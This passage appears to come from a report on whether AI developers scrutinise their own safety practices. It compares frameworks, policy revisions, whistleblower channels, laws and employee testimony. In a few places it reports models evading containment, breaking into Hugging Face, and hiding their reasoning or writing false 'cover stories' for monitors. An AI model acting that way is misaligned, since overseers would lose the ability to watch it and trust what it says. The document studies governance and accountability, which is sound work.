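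The threshold also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, because the halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers adequate. Read literally, the rule doesn't require a halt if OpenAI has already specified those safeguards when it crosses the threshold, though it must still apply them.

OpenAI then announced that it was rewriting the framework. It said that models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could reflect what the company has learned, since it now knows much more about such models. But a company that rewrites a limit just as its models reach it deserves close attention, and it will be useful to compare the old instruction to halt with whatever replaces it.

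### Whether an inward finding can stop anything

Suppose the engineer in the hypothetical case proves that her company allowed one attempt at each biology question when its framework required ten. At Anthropic, a substantiated report leads to "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and the company must promptly tell the board if the report involves a material safety risk. OpenAI also promises proportionate correction. Either company might well hold back the model while it reran the test, but neither framework requires it to.

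Anthropic's yearly outside review is even weaker. It covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether they worked, and the policy sets no consequence for a bad result. If a reviewer found that Anthropic had skipped a required step, the company could carry on without breaking any further promise.

The closest thing in Anthropic's policy to a threshold for the company's own conduct concerns secrecy. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers models that could automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. The outside reviewer gets an almost complete copy within a week of the board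 receiving it and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. This is the only case in which a finding about the company's own conduct has a fixed consequence, and it leads to more examination without requiring anyone to stop work.

OpenAI's standard of proof could connect findings about its own practices to its thresholds for outside threats. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A broken test makes that harder to rule out. If the engineer shows that the biology score is worthless, the company should therefore treat the model as if it might have crossed the threshold, and the rules for outside threats then apply. This follows from OpenAI's own reasoning, but someone with authority has to draw the conclusion, and the team leader in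 the example did not.

A company could adopt a rule that approval for a release lapses whenever someone shows that a required test was invalid, and returns once the company has rerun the test. Applying the rule would not require measuring the company's culture, and it would be hard to trigger by accident. Less conclusive findings should have milder consequences. If a third of safety staff said in a survey that they were afraid to object, stopping a training run would make little sense, but the company could require its board to commission an outside inquiry.

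OpenAI already has a rule like this for its models. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof therefore falls on people who want to continue, whereas the Challenger engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. No company has promised to respond similarly when its own engineers object.

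In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehaving models. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn these guidelines into rules. If it makes approval depend on all three areas, a failure in its own procedures could hold up training.

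### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's policy is the more detailed of the two on what happens after an employee reports a breach. The company lets staff report anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it promises to investigate promptly, fix any breach it confirms, and document the report and its findings. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticising a company) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

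Anthropic released a separate noncompliance policy internally in February 2026 and posted it in March. The policy added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The airline mechanics in Dekker's account never reported their working conditions because they thought the conditions were normal. A person in that position won't file an accusation but might ask a question, so the informal route could matter more than it seems.

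The main policy does not name an investigator. The Responsible Scaling Officer can receive a complaint about a release that he or she approved, and also interprets the policy. The officer could therefore decide that the policy allowed the release. Complaints about the officer's conduct can go to a board member, but an employee who objects to the officer's interpretation may not see this as a complaint about conduct, and could send the objection to the officer.

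Anthropic has not committed to publishing how many reports it receives. The board's quarterly updates include unsubstantiated reports, while the public may hear about a serious confirmed case if the company chooses to announce it. A count alone would be hard to interpret, since zero reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that people were afraid to report problems. Regular figures on how many reports came in, how many the company confirmed and how long each took would be more useful and would reveal little confidential information.

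OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations through the company's general Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024. The company also runs an anonymous integrity hotline. It promises to track and investigate concerns about the framework, but has no equivalent of Anthropic's special route for complaints about the official in charge. OpenAI's legal document lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user complaints. Response teams then look for the root cause, and the company may hold a retrospective "if needed".

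Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (September 2026) that OpenAI was rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. OpenAI already had a hotline but evidently thought it needed something else, which is a reason not to infer much from the existence of a reporting channel.

### Learning or loosening at Anthropic

Anthropic has revised its framework more often than most companies and logs the changes, so it is a good case for applying the drift researchers' proposed test of whether changes reflect learning or normalisation. The table lists the main changes, with a judgement on whether each made the rules stricter or looser.

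| Version | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An early level of autonomous ability prompts more testing instead of automatic safeguards | Looser | Ability at that level did not require the stronger safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | General requirements replace a fixed testing effort and a sixfold safety margin | Looser | Specific methods date quickly, and nobody can yet calculate the right margin |
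| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Stricter | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risk |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter | To clarify when it needs stronger safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
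| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are the likelier danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unilateral promise to pause; new risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure | A lone pause could leave the least careful companies setting the pace |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter | None in the log |
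| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser | Some details are too sensitive for a growing company |

The looser rules mostly concern what Anthropic may build and how it must test or protect it, while several of the stricter ones let other people examine its reasoning. Anthropic has therefore given itself more freedom to act but made its decisions easier to criticise. The July 2026 change goes against this pattern because fewer employees may now be able to object if the public version of the report is misleading. Anthropic's policy relies on employees who have read the full report to do this. The restriction is sensible, but what Vaughan calls structural secrecy often begins with sensible restrictions.

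Two of the changes look more like normalisation in context. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and in the revision that followed it dropped the margin. The company argued that the science could not support such a precise figure, which is probably true, but it still changed the standard to match its practice, as happened with the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines. The change to the insider rule took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that security standard. Its argument about insiders may be sound, but the timing suggests that the change was prompted by a launch rather than a discovery about insiders.

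The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matters most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now calls the issue a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the most careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

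*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy's rewrite by someone at Anthropic, argues that the company could always revise its policy and that many readers had wrongly thought it was binding itself permanently. Earlier versions had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. The first is unlikely to arise soon because several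 leading companies are close together, and the second can't arise if even one competitor with such a model is unable to make that case. Anthropic also states that it may pause in any other circumstances, which it could do without a policy.

This revision counts against Anthropic on the proposed test, because its stated reason is competition and not a new finding about safety. But it doesn't fit the normalisation of deviance well, since that involves people no longer noticing that they have moved away from their standards, and Anthropic announced the change and argued for it publicly. The revision looks more like a deliberate trade-off. The test can show that Anthropic gave up the promise before having to keep it, but not whether the trade-off was a good one. That depends on whether one company pausing alone would make the world less safe.

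The two companies' policies led to different public positions in August. While OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The companies had different models and different incidents, so this doesn't prove that a fixed threshold makes a company more cautious. But Anthropic did give up a simple commitment that critics could cite. OpenAI's critics could point to a sentence containing the word "halt", while Anthropic's had to dispute the findings of a long risk assessment.

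### What the law adds

The European Commission's code deals with culture most directly. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign it promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to make sure that the people responsible for serious risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. Beyond the staff surveys described earlier, the code's signs of a healthy culture include that leaders explain the framework to staff, that employees can challenge decisions about risk, and that risk assessors have enough independence and the right incentives to resist pressure to take excessive risks. Other signs are that staff use the internal reporting channels and managers act on the reports, and that the company reminds employees every year of its whistleblower policy and does not retaliate against anyone who in good faith gives the authorities information about serious risks.

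These are good things to look for, and they answer the complaint that nobody can observe a culture. But they are only examples, and the code sets no minimum score. If a company's survey revealed widespread fear, the code would require an "appropriate" response without specifying one. The code's rules on self-assessment are firmer. At least once a year, every signatory must assess its own framework, including any cases in which it failed to follow the framework and why. If there is a risk of further failures, it must draw up a plan to put things right. This is close to the self-review Anthropic did in 2024.

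California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the strictest of the three on reporting. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. Each must give certain employees a way to report anonymously when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that it has broken the law. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report.

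The monthly update is a small but useful requirement. A warning can still fail, but the employee will know that it is stuck and can take it to the state's attorney general with legal protection. The main weakness is that the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for biological danger would qualify, but a product engineer who happened to notice the faulty test script might not. This matters because many warnings in the disasters Turner studied came from people whose job was something else.

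SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents as harms and dangerous behaviour involving models, so a skipped test that has not yet hurt anyone would not count.

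A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Making these voluntary promises enforceable is the law's most important contribution to companies' scrutiny of their own practices, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

OpenAI has two frameworks, and it has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that counts under California's law. OpenAI (2026) describes the other, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation for its own approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold for a disaster, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It defines its top tier of cyber ability in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, which Astra crossed, but it does not require OpenAI to halt development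 at that tier. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is too high, and says that it may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable. Its strictest statement about stopping its own work is therefore not in the document it offers for legal enforcement. There may be an innocent reason, since the Preparedness Framework is older and serves other purposes.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no anonymous reporting channel like California's. It therefore adds little to companies' scrutiny of their own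 practices beyond requiring them to publish their promises, though a regulator with its own staff may ask about matters the law does not mention.

### How outsiders have graded the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues that scored xAI's risk culture, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The most informative figure is the 52% a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, because it shows how much companies could improve by copying each other and how much would require practices none of them has tried. Hardly any company had stated its risk tolerance in numbers or specified the level of AI capability at which it would pause development.

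*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions OpenAI's framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. It concludes that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and lets the chief executive deploy even very dangerous models. This reading of the text is fair, since management can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But the text alone doesn't show how much a framework affects decisions, because this one still influenced the costly Astra slowdown.

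The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, which they called "moving the goalposts". They thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. OpenAI slowed Astra the following month, so its remaining commitment evidently still had some effect.

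The grades have some limitations. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers relied largely on public documents, news reports and company disclosures, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. One of the four, Mistral, replied that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. This is a reasonable defence of open models, but Mistral's reply doesn't cover how it handles warnings from its own staff.

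Graders who rely on documents will tend to reward good writing. Anthropic scores well partly because it publishes its rules, its revisions and some of its own lapses. A company that published nothing would give critics less to quote. Outside reviewers can check more when they have inside access, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026.

Even basic facts about who does the work can be hard to establish from outside. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed. The version of the Preparedness Framework in force at the time dated from April 2025, and reading it could not have settled the dispute.

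## What employees and former employees have reported

In the summer of 2026, people who worked at OpenAI could tell whether the company still had a preparedness team, but outsiders reading its documents could not. Employees see whether a test ran as planned and how a manager responded to bad news, which a published framework cannot show. They also have careers and shares to protect and sometimes grievances, and confidentiality agreements stop them from showing their evidence.

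### The disputes of 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. *OpenAI Exodus* recounts that he publicly accused the company of growing hostile to safety, neglecting it while preparing its next models, and breaking an explicit promise of computing power for his team. As co-leader, he knew how much computing power the team got. Hostility is harder to establish, because an executive who turns down a request may just have other priorities. Leike had argued with the company's leaders for some time before he left. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.

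The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit because he had lost trust in the leadership, refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the threat to shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and promised not to. It also released former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

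In June, thirteen people published a letter called "A Right to Warn". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. All the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories' main complaint, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, was that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who went public after other routes had failed.

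The signers described no particular unsafe decision, which presumably prompted the headline of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The article describes a cycle that its writer had seen at Meta and Google before it reached AI companies. Executives back a safety team for a while, then lose enthusiasm as commercial incentives take over, and the team's funding shrinks. Some of its members go public. The company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Leike's account fits this cycle closely.

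That September, William Saunders, who had signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This first-hand claim was more specific than the letter, and OpenAI could have checked it against its own access records. Saunders also doubted that the company would be ready in time for much more capable systems, but that was a forecast. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same year, which met part of the letter's second request, but it still had not promised staff a way to take concerns to an independent outside body.

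### Complaints that executives heard first

A company has the fairest chance to respond when employees complain internally before anyone goes public. Two cases from 2026 began this way.

In February, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, the month before. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, and had told colleagues that the company's protections for children were too weak. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation absolutely false. No public evidence shows that her objection led to her dismissal. Her case also shows how an employment dispute can draw attention away from a safety complaint. OpenAI could test its protections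 for children without settling the dispute over her conduct.

The better-documented complaint came months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 29 September, which said that two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke to the paper anonymously, said OpenAI added no new security protocols.

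This testimony is unusually good because the reporters saw the messages instead of relying on anyone's memory, and the employees wrote the warning before they knew what would happen. Someone had detected the danger and escalated it to people with the power to act, and those people chose not to, so a better hotline would not have helped.

The claim that OpenAI added no protocols is weaker, because it comes from two employees who may not have known what other teams were doing. Executives at a large AI company also receive many warnings, and the story does not show how many equally worried emails that spring were followed by no incident. OpenAI's technical report supports part of the account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the report's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Those signals came from the models'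 behaviour, not the emails, so the concession supports the general complaint that OpenAI reacted slowly but does not confirm what the executives told the two employees.

### The July letter

After the Hugging Face incident, employees of several leading AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signers a day after the letter's release, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and they asked for tools to deliberately slow that process. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

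The letter is strong evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common among the people building it, but much weaker evidence of how any company treats warnings, since the signers accused nobody of ignoring one. The endorsements also made signing fairly safe. An employee risks far less by signing a letter that her chief executive supports than by reporting that her manager skipped a test, so a company's many signatures don't prove that its staff feel free to speak.

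### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes for civilisation to heart. He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

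Coxon had worked at both companies, so he could compare attitudes that few people have seen up close. But his comparison is an impression, and he mostly argues about whether anyone should be in this race. Nolan doesn't mention whether Coxon complained through an internal channel or whether Anthropic replied. It's not clear what he could have reported, because Anthropic's noncompliance channel is for breaches of its framework, and building more capable models doesn't breach that framework.

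Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as an unhappy outlier. Their statements also suggest that Anthropic's staff can talk openly about extinction, though their chief executive does so too. Stronger evidence of openness would be a named, current employee publicly describing a specific test that the company had botched.

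David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on whether AI companies examine their own practices. Robinson, who said he had led the writing of the safety reports for the company's main product launches, argued in The Atlantic on 3 October that its "culture is broken." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch article, quotes his central argument. He says OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing its safeguards after problems appear in released products, and he thinks this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable.

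Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and knew how it described its safety work to the public, so he was well placed to notice a gap between the reports and the practice. But the argument in these passages doesn't depend on inside knowledge, because OpenAI openly defends releasing models gradually and learning from the results. The argument is also incomplete. Robinson wants AI companies to adopt standards like those of aviation and nuclear power, but aviation became safe partly by investigating its crashes. Trial and error is reasonable as long as each error is survivable and the company corrects its cause. His claim that the failures are growing is therefore the important one, and OpenAI's incident records could confirm or refute it.

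WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it added safeguards, and had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standard. These decisions are evidence against the idea that nobody at OpenAI will stop a launch. They do not resolve Robinson's complaint about waiting for failures, because the company tightened its rules after a serious failure. WBHP's summary of Robinson's essay mentions no internal complaint before he resigned.

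### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, and others favoured keeping the best models for internal use.

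The sources reported several things that employees could have seen for themselves. They said the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, similarly reported in December that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The sources' other main claim was that executives had lost touch with the danger and might put profits first. This may be correct, but it is an inference about what executives think, and an employee who never attends their meetings has limited evidence for it.

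Staff had raised these fears internally, and neither company denied that the debates were happening. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. The first point is a good answer to employees who want to confine the best models to the company, since several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer could use. But it doesn't address how executives will decide when safety and revenue conflict.

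### The October dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI's first public statement accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" but did not identify the information or anyone who received it (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways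 with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their version to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had published an article about Astra's design, and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

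- Korbak said a manager told him, verbally, that OpenAI was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he objected that "talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said that he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
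- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said its investigation found that the three had broken clear policies. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

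OpenAI dismissed the three, two of whom had investigated its worst known incident, and accuses all three of mishandling information. By their own accounts, Balesni shared edited material with outsiders and Wang opened an email not meant for her. Nobody has published the policies at issue, the shared material or the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair, whether they were a pretext, or whether the answers are the same for all three.

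OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. Forlini found that OpenAI had not linked the dismissals to communication with METR, but its reply that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator implies that this work was at least part of the problem. This implication is consistent with Korbak's account of what his manager told him. But it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to punish him for helping METR, because he could have sent METR something without permission.

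OpenAI says its policies were clear. The three people it dismissed say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was writing its rules as it went, and that they followed the norms of the time. A third party could check these accounts against dated copies of the policies, which would show what was in force, and old messages, which would show what managers had allowed. If the written rules were strict but managers had approved looser habits for months, both sides could be telling the truth, and the fault would not lie only with the three.

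OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, for leaking. Aschenbrenner said, in an account Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*, that he had asked three outside researchers for comments on a safety document after removing anything sensitive, and that the company had already warned him over an earlier memo criticising its security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. The resemblance may mean that the company uses confidentiality rules against critics, but it may also mean that safety researchers, who tend to have friends at outside research groups, are more likely than other staff to share documents.

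### How confidentiality rules can silence people

Current employees who don't believe the three researchers can still become more cautious if they are unsure what the offence was. The researchers wrote in their letter that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." If OpenAI had announced that someone sent model weights to a friend, staff would know to avoid that and could keep talking to evaluators. When the only description is "sensitive information," a careful person will avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including many conversations that the company needs.

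They have an obvious interest in saying so, and no survey from before and after the dismissals shows that staff became more afraid. Still, the dismissals could plausibly have frightened staff. That fear would do the most damage to the work that inward scanning depends on, because an employee who helps an outside examiner has to share information about her employer's mistakes. Even a fair dismissal could frighten staff if the company kept the reasons vague.

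OpenAI has good reasons to enforce confidentiality and perhaps to say little. Records of how its models broke into another company could help an attacker, and publishing the details of a dismissal could expose the company to a lawsuit or embarrass the people it dismissed. An internal memo OpenAI gave to NPR included the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", but staff can't verify that if they never learn why a colleague left.

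A company could protect its secrets and still reduce the guesswork. It could write down what staff may tell an approved evaluator, name someone who can settle doubtful cases within hours, and give dismissed employees written reasons. Before dismissing anyone who has worked on an investigation of the company, it could ask a board committee to review the evidence. If people trusted the committee, its approval could reassure them even if it didn't publish the details.

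The letter asked OpenAI to clarify its rules for working with outside groups, and the unnamed research leader who wrote the memo "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The researchers had also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

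People who complain publicly are not a random sample of a company's staff. Employees who are satisfied with how their managers handled a warning rarely publish essays about it, and reporters would rarely cover them if they did. Mills's sources knew about the internal debates and agreed to talk to her, and some worked outside the two companies. Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, but we can't tell from them what share of thousands of employees agree. Korbak and colleagues report 394 OpenAI signers of the July letter. That count is more useful, though the people who did not sign could have disagreed with the letter, feared their managers or never got round to signing.

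A company with more worried employees can have fewer public critics. For example, two companies might each have 1,000 safety-relevant employees. At the first, 10% have a serious worry about how the company works, and 30% of those feel able to say so publicly, which produces 30 critics. At the second, 40% are worried but only 5% of those feel able to speak publicly, which produces 20. The second company has four times as many worried employees but a better reputation because fewer of them criticise it. These figures are invented, but the problem affects every comparison of AI companies based on who has criticised them. Nolan notes that Anthropic had received few public rebukes from departing staff before Coxon. That may reflect a better culture, more loyalty, or that people who choose to work there already accept its argument for taking part in the AI race.

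Testimony is stronger evidence of bad practices when it would be unlikely at a well-run company. Someone who believes that nobody should build superintelligence could resign from even the most careful developer, so a resignation on those grounds is weak evidence about how that developer works. An executive at a well-run company would be much less likely to answer a warning about monitoring by citing the launch date. The two employees' emails are therefore better evidence about OpenAI's practices than a far longer essay about the future of AI.

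Both sides have motives that affect how far to trust them, but motives rarely settle who is right. A former employee may want to justify leaving, win an argument with an old boss or promote a policy. Coxon openly urged other researchers to act. But many current and former employees own shares that would lose value if the public took their warnings seriously, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his. The companies have more money at stake. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing a share listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped to list at more than $1 trillion. Marcus predicts that anyone who sues OpenAI over harm from its agents will use the ignored emails as evidence. That prospect gives OpenAI a strong legal reason to admit very little, so an admission against its interests, such as its concession about the early signals, deserves more weight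 than a denial.

Agreement between witnesses counts for more when they could not have copied one another. Employees of AI companies read the same forums, know each other and sign the same letters, so ten similar posts may reflect one widely shared opinion. But some of the accounts of OpenAI have separate origins. In 2024 Leike described a safety team short of computing power, and Saunders described weak security. Two years later, other employees described pressure to finish tests on time, and Robinson described a habit of fixing problems only after they appeared. These people did different jobs and reported different problems, but all of them thought OpenAI put speed ahead of precaution. That pattern justifies an investigation, even though no single account proves it. There is less public evidence about Anthropic, because its employees have mostly criticised the AI race and have revealed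 little about how the company handles specific warnings.

Confidentiality makes these accounts harder to judge. Korbak cannot publish what he sent to METR without doing what OpenAI accuses him of, and OpenAI cannot publish it without revealing what it wants to protect. Public testimony will therefore often be least specific about the most important facts. Legal protection for people who take evidence to the authorities helps a little, since regulators can read documents that the public can't.

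### Complaints that a company can investigate

Many of these complaints combine the objection that a company does something badly, such as monitoring its tests, with the objection that it should not be building the technology at all, or not at this speed. A company can find and fix the first kind of problem by examining its own practices, but this cannot settle whether it should be building the technology, because it could follow every safety procedure perfectly and still build something its critics think nobody should build.

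| Complaint | Who made it | What an internal investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team did not get the computing power it was promised | Leike | Records of how the company allocated its computers |
| Engineers could have stolen models | Saunders | Access rights and logs for the period |
| Executives put the test schedule ahead of monitoring | Two OpenAI employees | The emails, the monitoring in place and who approved the schedule |
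| Staff do not know what they may tell evaluators | Korbak and colleagues | Dated policies, managers' past approvals and an anonymous survey |
| Failures are growing under trial and error | Robinson | The size and causes of incidents over several years |
| Executives may put profits before safety | Mills's sources | Past decisions in which a safety recommendation would have cost money |
| Nobody should race to build superintelligence | Coxon | Nothing that would settle it |

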